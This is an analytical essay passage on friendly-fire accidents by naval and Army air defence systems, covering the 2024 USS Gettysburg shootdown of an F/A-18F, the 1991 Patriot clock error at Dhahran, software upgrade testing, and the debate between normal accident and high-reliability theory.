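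Johnston and colleagues planned to test the combination by comparing eight six-person teams that had the training and the display with eight that had neither. Their measures included how accurately team members ranked threats and how well they exchanged information and supported one another. Four teams had completed the experiment by June 1999, 11 years after the shootdown.

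## How do faults in linked systems combine faster than people can stop them?

TADMUS was designed to help officers make better use of correct data, but it could do little for a crew whose equipment did not receive or display that data properly. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two US Navy F/A-18F fighters over the Red Sea because its crew mistook them for cruise missiles. The first shot destroyed one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

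Several systems that help a ship recognise friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the people who might have stopped the second shot had about a minute to do it.

### Perrow's two properties

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In it, he identified two properties that make small faults more likely to add up to disasters.

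The first is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. For example, landing a helicopter on a cruiser is a routine job for the flight deck, but on the *Gettysburg* it limited what the air defence crew could detect. The ship had to reduce its radar coverage during a landing, probably because a powerful beam is dangerous to a helicopter at close range.

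The second is tight coupling, which means one event leads to the next with little time or slack for correction. The Patriot battery that shot down Lieutenant White in 2003 was tightly coupled because its missiles launched almost as soon as the launchers were ready.

A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. Perrow considered a dam tightly coupled but fairly simple, since a failure spreads quickly but in ways engineers can foresee. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to sort out a muddle. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, people need longer to understand a problem and have less time to do so. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, but other researchers dispute this conclusion.

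### The night of the shootdown

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises its findings, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the most detailed timeline from the 152-page report, which the Navy released with heavy redactions.

The cruiser *Gettysburg* commanded air defence for a strike group led by the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*. The group had just entered the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had been attacking ships for more than a year. On the evening of 21 December, the *Truman* launched air strikes on Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected, and according to AP, ships in the group spent several hours defending themselves.

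Commanders then switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. When the defending aircraft were ordered home, three lined up to land on the carrier. The *Gettysburg*'s system showed two of them as "unknown", and the crew decided they were cruise missiles.

The crew of the leading jet saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The crew of the next jet saw the explosion, followed by a second launch. They accelerated and dived, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

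Accounts disagree about when the shots were fired. Air Force Times puts both between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. Greenwich time (2.25 to 2.26 a.m. local time). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* puts the first shortly before 2 a.m., and a Navy official said at the time that it happened at around 3 a.m. The difference doesn't affect the analysis, which depends on the intervals between events. TWZ also reports that the second jet was about a minute behind the first.

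### Faults that hid other faults

According to TWZ, the cruiser's IFF intermittently displayed old replies or failed to show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted form that succeeded Mode 4. It also sometimes failed to match replies with tracks from a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the crew changed shifts while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the malfunction.

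The second way to recognise a friendly aircraft was Link 16, the data link between the ships and aircraft. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that each unit automatically broadcasts its position and identity in a Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI) message. The *Gettysburg* had lost the link repeatedly in the preceding weeks. On the night of the shootdown, the link went down for about three hours and apparently returned more than two hours before the shots. The investigators still listed a problem with PPLI messages among the ship's deficiencies.

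If only one of the two systems had been faulty, the operators could have noticed a contradiction, such as a track with a friendly position report but no IFF reply. But neither system marked the jets as friendly, so their outputs did not conflict. Air Force Times quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

A simple calculation shows why this belief mattered. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a track near the carrier is ten times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. If IFF and Link 16 are both working, a friendly aircraft shows neither signal only once in 1,000 cases, while a missile never shows either. The odds that a silent track is a missile are then

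1 : (10 × 1/1,000) = 100 : 1

or about 99%. If both systems are so unreliable that half of all friendly aircraft show neither signal, the odds are

1 : (10 × 1/2) = 1 : 5

or about 17%. The screen looks the same in both cases. An operator who doesn't know about the faults will reasonably be almost certain that the track is hostile, and will be badly wrong.

The crew also had less radar coverage than usual. The cruiser's own coverage remained reduced for the helicopter until shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that carries a large radar above the fleet, could normally have filled part of the gap, but its radar was also having trouble. The crew may therefore have missed some of the jets' earlier movements. An aircraft that first appears on the screen already heading towards the fleet is harder to recognise, and looks much more like an attack, than one an operator has followed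 since it left the carrier.

Knowing the flight plan could have made up for some of this, but the *Gettysburg* had not taken part in planning the strikes. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), members of the watch did not understand when aircraft would leave and return. Some people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

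That mistake was easy to make. The first jet was a refueling tanker. Its pilot described landing on the carrier twice that night and taking off again each time, in an account that leaked onto social media and that the investigators later reprinted. Someone who had counted the tanker as back would have been right until it took off again. Since all friendly aircraft had supposedly landed and there had just been a real missile attack, the obvious explanation for an unknown track heading for the carrier was another missile.

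The cruiser's separation from the rest of the group made all these problems harder to discover. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Earlier, the Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. A strike group official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try another way. A cruiser operating alone has little need to tell dozens of returning fighters apart from missiles, so its crew would have had few occasions to see how badly its equipment did this.

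Some people knew the equipment was unreliable. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the system the cruiser uses to work with other units, including in identification and track sharing. But crew members did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, according to TWZ, and Air Force Times says the strike group left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed. The Navy later corrected the software.

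### Why people elsewhere saw friendly aircraft

At 11.25, the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, where a cruise missile was supposed to be. Someone then said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

Each ship on a data link builds its own picture from its own sensors and whatever it receives from other units, so two ships' screens can show the same aircraft with different identities. If the jets were broadcasting their positions correctly, the strike group's staff could see them as friendly while a fault on the *Gettysburg* kept that label off its screens. The carrier's crew also had an advantage because they were expecting the jets to land.

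Station HYPO mentions an early report that the downed jet was not transmitting on Link 16. If that is true, the staff's blue symbols must have come from another source, such as a working IFF interrogator. Either way, the strike group had information that could have saved the jets, but the people deciding whether to fire did not have it in front of them.

This problem differed from the one on the *Vincennes*, where the correct altitude was on a console in the same room. On the *Gettysburg*, an operator who checked every number on the screen might still have seen no friendly label. A telephone call to the carrier could have established whether the aircraft was friendly, if anyone had seen a reason to ask.

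### How much time was there?

The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) gives rough positions based on leaked accounts that the Navy had not confirmed at the time. The three jets were about five miles apart and some 20 miles from the carrier *Truman*. The cruiser *Gettysburg* was ten miles behind the carrier, so the first jet was between 10 and 30 miles from the cruiser, depending on its direction from the carrier.

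The missile was an SM-2, which flies at about three times the speed of sound, or roughly half a nautical mile a second. It would have needed between 20 seconds and a minute to reach the jet. The second crew saw the first missile explode before the second one launched, which is consistent with this estimate.

According to the second pilot's leaked account, the remaining aircraft sent a mayday call. A landing signal officer, who guides aircraft onto the carrier, told the *Truman*'s captain, and the captain ordered all ships to abort any missiles they had launched. The table gives illustrative times for these steps, assuming that each missile flies for 40 seconds and that the second launches a minute after the first.

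| Event | Seconds after the first launch |
|---|---|
| The first missile hits | 40 |
| The second crew understands what has happened and calls mayday | 50 |
| *The second missile launches* | 60 |
| The landing signal officer works out who is firing and tells the captain | 65 |
| The captain orders the ships to abort | 75 |
| Someone on the *Gettysburg* hears the order and passes it on | 85 |
| An operator aborts the missile | 90 |
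| *The second missile reaches its target* | 100 |

On these assumptions, the order comes 30 seconds too late to prevent the second launch and only 10 seconds before the missile arrives. If one person has to ask for the message again, the order is too late for the second jet as well.

Messages can also get lost. TWZ reports that people either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. If a message passes through four people and each has a 90% chance of hearing it and acting on it at once, the chance that it gets through without delay is

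0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

A direct line from the aircraft to the cruiser's operators would help more than asking everyone in the chain to hurry. There would be only one person to convince, so the mayday at 50 seconds might come just in time to stop the launch at 60.

The strike group's staff were much slower than the people in the table. According to investigators quoted in Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group, gave no order to stop the engagement for "almost five minutes" after the first report at 11.25. At around 300 knots, jets five miles apart pass the same point a minute apart. The third jet would have reached the position where the cruiser had fired at the others by about 11.27, about three minutes before the delay ended. It is unclear why the crew did not fire at it.

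Somebody may have stopped the second missile sooner. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times says it was "deactivated", while the jet's crew said the missile's motor burned out and it passed behind them. These accounts could all be true. Some versions of the SM-2 home on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target, so switching off the beam can make the missile lose its target and fly past. If the *Gettysburg*'s crew did this, they corrected their own mistake within about a minute and a half of the first launch. But the missile may simply have missed.

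### What is a veto worth?

Hodges, not a computer, decided to engage. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, explained in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* that subordinate commanders have some freedom to act, and that senior officers are obliged to override orders that may be wrong or dangerous. The strike group's staff could therefore have vetoed the cruiser's shots, much as a Patriot crew can in automatic mode.

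A veto works only if

time to learn of the danger + time to decide + time to pass on the order < time until the harm

The staff probably could not have acted in time to stop the missile fired at the first jet. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the missile told investigators that there had been no warning before the shot. The staff would have had to notice the engagement, recognise the aircraft and get an abort order to the cruiser while the missile was in flight. If those steps take 90 seconds and the flight takes 40, the staff have no practical way to intervene.

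The second jet is a harder case because the staff had already heard about the first shot. Task & Purpose reports that investigators found the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. The investigators also wrote that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident.

This finding can be reconciled with the time budget. Before the first shot, there were hours in which someone could have told the new watch about the IFF fault or explained which aircraft were still flying. Before the second, a minute was enough only if someone was prepared to order a halt without first understanding what was happening. If ships always stopped firing when they heard "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, and investigated afterwards, the decision would take almost no time.

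Such a rule would be dangerous during a real attack. A cruise missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers about nine nautical miles a minute. If it flies close to the water, the curve of the earth may hide it from a ship's radar until it is 15 or 20 miles away, so a two-minute halt could use up all the warning the ship has. In its report on the December 2024 shootdown, *US Navy shoots down its own fighter jet amid fresh airstrikes*, The Christian Science Monitor noted that Houthi fire had given sailors only seconds to make decisions.

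A narrower rule could, for example, have a "Bittersweet" call stop ships from firing at anything on the carrier's landing approach while leaving them free to shoot elsewhere. An enemy could exploit this by sending a missile along the approach, but the gap in defenses would be much smaller than under a complete halt and would last only until someone had checked the tracks.

### Was the captain's decision wrong?

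The investigators blamed Hodges more than anyone else. They concluded that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly.

But a captain may not know information that was available to him, because he depends on his crew to pass it on. The investigators themselves found that Hodges had low situational awareness and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs or failed to voice concerns, and relied too much on the ship's technology. The heavy redactions also make it hard to judge how clear the "data points" would have been to someone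 who didn't already know the answer. The Army's criticism of the Patriot director in 2003 had the same weakness.

The case against Hodges is stronger for the period before the shots, when he didn't have to work out what was happening in seconds. TWZ quotes the investigators as saying that he had been able to understand and mitigate both the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency. He could have made sure that every new watch knew which systems were unreliable, and required a call to the carrier before anyone fired at an unknown track near its landing approach. He also knew that commanders had moved jets into an unplanned defensive role, so he had reason to expect friendly aircraft in unexpected places.

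Many of the other causes were outside his control. He did not choose to keep his ship away from the group for most of the previous six weeks or to shorten the joint exercise, and the IFF problem affected other ships too. The investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, "both in and beyond his control", had constrained him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

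More than 30 American warships took part in the campaign, and Business Insider calls this its most serious friendly-fire incident, which suggests that faulty IFF alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. But that doesn't rule out the equipment as a decisive factor or show that the captain made the difference, since the *Gettysburg* also had a new watch, reduced radar coverage and little recent practice with the group. Luck also played a part. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American drone by mistake, and the missiles failed to reach it only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

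The investigators' judgement and the systemic explanation are therefore compatible. Hodges probably had enough information to justify a check before firing, and he bears responsibility for not preparing his crew to make one. The Navy replaced him in January 2025, which could improve the *Gettysburg*'s preparation, but another captain would have depended on the same IFF equipment and on the strike group to tell him which aircraft were in the air.

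## Why does a software fix not end the problem?

The Navy corrected its ships' IFF software after the *Gettysburg* shootdown, and the Army issued several new versions of Patriot's software after 2003. A correction can remove a fault permanently if the fault lies in one place and engineers know what the right result is. Patriot's clock had a fault of this kind in 1991, and 28 American soldiers died the day before the correction arrived.

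### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the battery's computer had searched for the missile in the wrong place.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and examined only a small area around that point, called the range gate. (The IFF range gate on the *Vincennes* was a different device.) If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer treated it as a Scud. To place the gate, the computer needed the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection.

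The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds. But 1/10 has no exact form in binary, just as 1/3 has none in decimals, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. It cut off the remaining digits, which made each tick too short by about 0.000000095 seconds, according to the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*. In 100 hours the clock ticked 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, so the total error was

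3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud flying at 1,676 metres a second covers about 570 metres in that time. GAO puts the shift at 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. By GAO's figures, the gate was off by 55 metres after eight hours and by 137 metres after 20, when the system could no longer track a Scud. The error at Dhahran was far larger by either estimate, because the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

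The rounding error should have been harmless. As Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, and both times were wrong by almost the same amount. For pulses one second apart, subtracting one time from the other would leave an error of a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

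Skeel found that an earlier software change had stopped the timing errors from cancelling. Programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had written a more accurate time conversion, but they did not insert it in all of the half-dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so an error that would otherwise have been trivial remained a full third of a second and proved fatal.

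The Army had known for two weeks that the gate drifted. Israeli crews recorded their systems' data and reported the drift on 11 February. American commanders had avoided recording data because they feared that the recorders would shut Patriot down. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it had to arrange transport in wartime, and the software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February.

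Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. On 21 February, the Army warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the accident to this gap between developers and users.

The correction dealt with the clock error, and GAO could check it by repeating the calculations. The friendly-fire shootdowns are harder to correct because nobody can point to one wrong value. The computer that labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile was applying its broad criteria as written. Echo's launchers fired on the order "ready" because engineers had designed automatic mode to work that way. The *Gettysburg* had a software fault, but a helicopter landing and a change of watch are ordinary events that no programmer can remove.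 Engineers can still change criteria, modes and displays, but these changes usually create problems elsewhere.

### Stricter criteria miss more missiles

The obvious response to a false label is to make the criteria stricter. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the computer labels anything diving towards the battery as an anti-radiation missile if it exceeds a set speed. Friendly aircraft dive at 250 metres a second on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Missiles of all the types in the world average 450, with a standard deviation of 100. If both follow a bell curve, 10,000 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles would give these results:

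| Minimum speed for a "missile" label | Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles | Missiles missed |
|---|---|---|
| 350 metres a second | 228 | 16 |
| 400 metres a second | 13 | 31 |
| 450 metres a second | Fewer than 1 | 50 |

The first increase prevents about 214 false labels on aircraft but misses 15 more missiles, which may be a worthwhile tradeoff. The second prevents only 13 false labels and misses another 19 missiles. So tightening very loose criteria can prevent many false labels for each extra missile missed, but preventing the last few means missing far more missiles per label.

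Knowing the enemy's weapons greatly improves the trade-off. The RAF board wanted criteria based on the weapons Iraq actually had. If the enemy in this example has only fast missiles, averaging 550 metres a second with a standard deviation of 50, a minimum speed of 400 misses only about one in 740. But if intelligence has overlooked slower types and the enemy has the full range of missiles, the same setting misses 31 in 100.

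Dhahran was a real case of a test that was too strict. GAO's figures imply that the range gate was about 275 metres wide, since a shift of 55 metres was 20% of it. A gate five times as wide would have contained the Scud despite the clock error. But the gate was narrow to exclude other objects, and a wider one would have let more of them in.

### Gains against some threats, losses against others

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reported that testing and the 2003 war had both revealed significant problems with Patriot. The Army set out to fix them through a series of upgrades. It calls each new software package a Post-Deployment Build (PDB), and the first major one after the war was PDB-6.

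According to DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, Patriot with PDB-6 met its requirements against some ballistic missiles but not others, and its performance against aircraft and cruise missiles was mixed. It worked much better with other air defence units than it had in a 2002 demonstration, which was a real gain given how isolated some batteries had been in Iraq.

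The Army tested the next version, PDB-6.5, between November 2009 and July 2010. DOT&E's *Patriot/MEADS* reports that the system had improved against some types of threat and got worse against others. The test of PDB-7 showed the same pattern relative to PDB-6.5. The details are classified, so the public reports omit the types of threat and the size of the changes.

DOT&E does not publicly explain the losses. One possible reason is that all of Patriot's functions share a radar and a computer. If programmers make the radar spend more time searching for low-flying cruise missiles, it has less time to search for ballistic missiles higher up. New criteria can also move an object into a category with different rules. Programmers may not notice either effect if they test only the function they meant to improve. Similarly, the improved time conversion of 1991 was correct wherever programmers had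 used it, but they had not used it throughout the software.

Some of the losses may have had nothing to do with software. In the PDB-6.5 test, the Army combined simulated air pictures from two batteries for the first time, which may have made the test harder. Before the PDB-7 test, it transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy, and a less experienced crew can do worse with the same software.

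PDB-8 did better. The Army designed it partly to reduce false tracks and improve the identification of friendly aircraft, the two problems behind the 2003 shootdowns. In *PAC-3*, DOT&E judged it at least as effective as PDB-7. DOT&E also reported that it engaged all five targets in its operational test. The public reports mention classified shortfalls but no loss of performance against any type of threat, so an upgrade does not have to make something else worse. But testers also found new problems with how well the system suited its operators, and DOT&E told the Army to fix them.

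### More functions, harder work

The Army had developed PDB-6 to correct many of the faults that contributed to the 2003 shootdowns, and Hawley's team assessed how crews coped with it. In the months before the 2006 test, the team watched the test unit train and became alarmed because soldiers were completing the scheduled training events, but individuals and crews were not reaching their performance goals.

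During the test, the crews again shot down friendly aircraft, this time in simulation. Hawley writes that such mistakes, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". He mentions lost tracks, tracks that the system had matched wrongly and broken network connections, all similar to the problems of 2003. PDB-6 had not ended mistaken shots, and Hawley gives no count that would show whether it had made them rarer.

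The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard did. DOT&E agreed for some operations, and added that the new software had increased some operators' workload. The finding therefore doesn't rest only on Hawley, who had been warning the Army about crew performance for years, although the two agencies were judging the same test and so didn't confirm it independently.

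The Army also used the test to try a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, which resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis ship. If it worked, its staff would take over the decision to fire from the two operators in a battery's control station. Hawley thought it could be a significant improvement if it gave people a better picture quickly enough. The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* both had combat information centres, and their crews still misidentified aircraft.

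DOT&E found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements with PDB-6, PDB-6.5, PDB-7 or PDB-8, which were tested between 2006 and November 2017. In its report on PDB-6.5, the office said that the system's complexity had exceeded operators' capabilities as well as their training.

One reason for the delay is that the Army has a better procedure for fixing equipment than for fixing training. If a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager must submit a "get well" plan before the Army releases the system, and an evaluator monitors the repairs. According to Hawley, the evaluators of PDB-6 believed they had no authority to require a similar plan from the commands responsible for training and could only tell them about the problem. The request to release PDB-6 mostly did not address the crews' difficulties, and Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support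 it on the promise of later fixes.

Software can also make the work easier. The Defense Post describes a year-long test of an upgraded Patriot that replaced pixelated shapes and a complicated directory with status pages and a search function. One sergeant said that trainees would need to know only keywords, not memorise a whole database. That would free time for training on difficult engagements. But an operator who can find a page quickly may still not recognise that the label on it is wrong.

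### What a test leaves out

Trying everything is out of the question. Suppose that 20 conditions can each be normal or abnormal, such as a data link, a transponder, a neighbouring radar or the crew's experience. Combined with the eight Patriot configurations described earlier, this gives

2²⁰ × 8 ≈ 8.4 million situations

At 15 minutes each, testing them all once would take about 239 years.

Testers can catch many faults by testing abnormal conditions in pairs. There are 190 pairs, so trying each one in every configuration takes 1,520 runs, or about 16 days of continuous testing. But the *Gettysburg* had at least five problems at once, including faulty IFF and a new watch that did not know about the fault. Trying every set of five would take about three and a half years, and each run would still show only how one crew acted on one occasion.

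A shortage of simulators limited the Army's tests of Patriot. For PDB-6, a Patriot software upgrade, the Army still had only one simulator that could load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, said in its *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, which covers 2005, that this ruled out a robust evaluation of a whole battalion, and it recommended one or two more simulators. A test of a single battery cannot reproduce what happened on 2 April 2003, when several batteries seemed to confirm the same nonexistent missile.

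A second simulator was ready for PDB-6.5. But in 2010, seven years after the loss of the Tornado, DOT&E was still asking the Army to model IFF in its simulators and to conduct a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target. Both requests concerned problems that had been central to the shootdown.

The PDB-6.5 test also left out the phases on sustained operations and working with other units. DOT&E had approved a smaller test because the software changes were less extensive than expected. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the size of a change does not reliably predict its effects. The time conversion that caused the failure at Dhahran was one small routine, and its error became serious only after many hours of continuous running.

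Tests also tend to neglect the crew. Hawley found that the PDB-6 testers were interested mainly in hardware and software, and thought questionnaires could cover most of the human side. Army test rules made this more likely by classifying soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of system performance. Planners often restricted or scripted events to work around crews' weaknesses. A scripted test cannot check the Army's old assumption that operators will catch the computer's classification errors.

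If test crews are poorly trained, nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from the software or the people. Hawley therefore wants the Army to train crews properly before testing. That makes it easier to compare one version of the software with another, but the results may overstate how well the system would work in ordinary units with newly trained officers, like the battery that shot down the Tornado. The inexperienced crews in the PDB-7 test may have accidentally given a more realistic picture of Patriot at war.

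Adding the events of 2003 to the next test would only partly solve the problem. Hawley and Mares (2007) argue in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that those events belong to a larger class of surprises, and that future battles will produce others, some quite different. A crew that has learned to recognise the false track of 2 April may not recognise a different kind of surprise.

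Connecting more systems makes testing harder still. The Army's new command system links Patriot's radars and launchers with other sensors, so a battery should be less likely to have to fight alone. But testers need a reliable simulation of every sensor on the network. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense*, a November 2023 test was inadequate for judging effectiveness because the simulation tools for a new radar were immature.

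### What the Navy did after the *Gettysburg*

The Navy has worked on both software and training. A senior officer told TWZ in December 2025 that since the shootdown the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Another said the Navy had found the IFF problem across the fleet, not just on cruisers. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface and mine warfare.

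Other ships had the same fault, so one repair can protect every crew that has the same software. But many crews had been fighting with unreliable identification. The officer said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing its backlog of software problems. Another official, quoted by Breaking Defense, could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had dealt with everything that might happen.

Test results published in 2026 give little reassurance. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* describes trials in March 2025 on USS *Chosin*, a cruiser of the same class as the *Gettysburg*. In some trials, the *Chosin* shared radar data with a destroyer through the Cooperative Engagement Capability network. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF had sometimes failed to match replies to tracks from this network. The trials revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network before mechanical and electrical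 trouble aboard the *Chosin* cut the testing short.

DOT&E also found a newer version of Aegis not operationally suitable because of concerns about its reliability and availability. Testing of the wider series continued to raise concerns about the stability of the display software and the radar. There was too little data to judge the series' effectiveness, and the Navy expects to finish testing it in fiscal year 2027.

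These results leave the Navy without public evidence that its ships now identify friendly aircraft more reliably. They do not show that the repairs failed, though. The *Chosin* trials took place only three months after the shootdown, so they may have come before most of the corrections, and DOT&E does not say whether any of the problems involved IFF.

A period without another shootdown would be weak evidence too that the repairs had worked. Suppose the fleet averaged one such accident every two years of combat. Even if the repairs had achieved nothing, the chance of no accident would be about 37% over two years and about 5% over six. Counting how often ships mislabel friendly aircraft would give an answer much sooner. A drop from 100 such errors a month to 50 would be obvious almost at once.

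### When one repair is enough

A fix can be worth making even if it does not end all friendly fire. SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon's advisers thought such accidents likely whenever the sky was as crowded as it was over Iraq, but still wanted more done to limit them. A shootdown usually happens only when several things go wrong together, so fixing just one of them can prevent it.

The cockpit warning that the RAF commander proposed for every IFF failure could have alerted the Tornado's crew. It also avoids the trade-off in the computer's criteria, because it would not make real missiles harder to shoot down. But it would still need a sensor that detects the failure and a return procedure that keeps aircraft away from Patriot batteries, which the 2003 procedures did not do.

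The strongest argument for the Navy's spending on software is that it could restore an Aegis safeguard against a captain's mistakes. According to the blog Station HYPO, Aegis automatically interrogates a target before any missile launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If this is right, the safeguard probably failed on the *Gettysburg* because the ship's IFF did not register the jets' replies. Repairing the IFF would restore the safeguard. Had it been working, it might have stopped both shots, whatever the crew believed about the tracks.

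Reliable IFF would probably have prevented two of the four shootdowns, the Tornado in 2003 and the F/A-18F in 2024. It would not have saved Flight 655, whose transponder was working. It also would not have helped Lieutenant White if Hawley is right that the battery was tracking a missile that did not exist. Even if White's transponder had answered every interrogation, the computer would have had no basis for connecting the replies with the false track. Preventing those two accidents would have taken other changes, such as a clear display of altitude or a "ready" order that could not fire a missile.

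Better equipment can also lose part of its benefit when crews come to rely on it. Suppose IFF fails on one friendly aircraft in 100, and crews, knowing this, fire on 10% of the friendly aircraft that do not reply. They shoot at one friendly aircraft in 1,000. An upgrade cuts IFF failures to one in 1,000, but crews are now more confident that an aircraft that does not reply is hostile, and they fire on half of the friendly aircraft that do not reply. They now shoot at one friendly aircraft in 2,000, so a tenfold cut in IFF failures has only halved the rate at which crews fire on friendly aircraft.

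## Can better-run organisations prevent these accidents?

How well crews use better equipment depends partly on how the armed forces train them, staff their posts and write their orders. Safety researchers disagree about how much good management can achieve. Charles Perrow believed that in some systems no organisation could prevent every serious accident. Some researchers believe careful organisations can, others that engineers can rule out dangerous combinations, and others that the problems begin years earlier, when a government buys the system.

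### Are some accidents inevitable?

Perrow's view, known as normal accident theory, applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, as the *Gettysburg*'s air defences were. His main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which Scharre describes. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

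Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem, because it is hard to organise for both tight coupling and complexity. As *Machine Failing* explains, tight coupling calls for central control, because a small fault can spread before people have time to consult one another, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the details. In 2003, the lieutenant whose battery shot down the Tornado could fire on her own authority but couldn't see the wider air picture. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force took over the decision, which gave decision-makers a wider picture but slowed them down.

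Even so, Perrow writes in a passage that Scharre quotes that trying harder to reduce failures "will help a great deal". But he thought it would not be enough for some systems, and that people would have to accept the risk of those systems, shut them down or radically redesign them.

Scharre applies this to weapons and concludes that accidents are rare but inevitable over a long enough time. The difficulty is that "long enough" could mean almost anything. Suppose an air defence force has a 10% chance each year of shooting down a friendly aircraft. The chance of at least one such accident in 30 years is

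1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If better management cuts the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance of an accident over 30 years falls to about 3%. Either force would eventually have an accident if it used its systems indefinitely, but the better-managed one will probably retire its equipment first. Scharre himself accepts that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s. Perrow's theory would be weakened if a force's accident rate kept falling towards zero, for more than a few years, while its systems stayed just as complex and tightly coupled.

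The rival view, high-reliability theory, began with organisations that seemed to have achieved this. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) attributes such records to a set of habits. People in these organisations treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, keep track of what is happening on the front line and prepare to recover from mistakes. They also let whoever knows most make the decision, regardless of rank. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a junior sailor can halt a landing. This last habit is an answer to Perrow's dilemma, because it lets authority move from one person to another.

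The safety records of the Navy's carriers and nuclear submarines are the best evidence that well-run organisations can prevent accidents. *Machine Failing* objects that many of the military operations in these studies took place outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals. A flight deck crew can wave off a landing jet and let it try again, but an air defence crew that waits may lose its ship, as the captain of the *Stark* nearly did in 1987.

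The habits can also do harm. High-reliability theorists usually see experienced people's ability to work around procedures as a strength. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing*, the captain had grown used to running the ship's navigation system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions, and this mode removed built-in safeguards.

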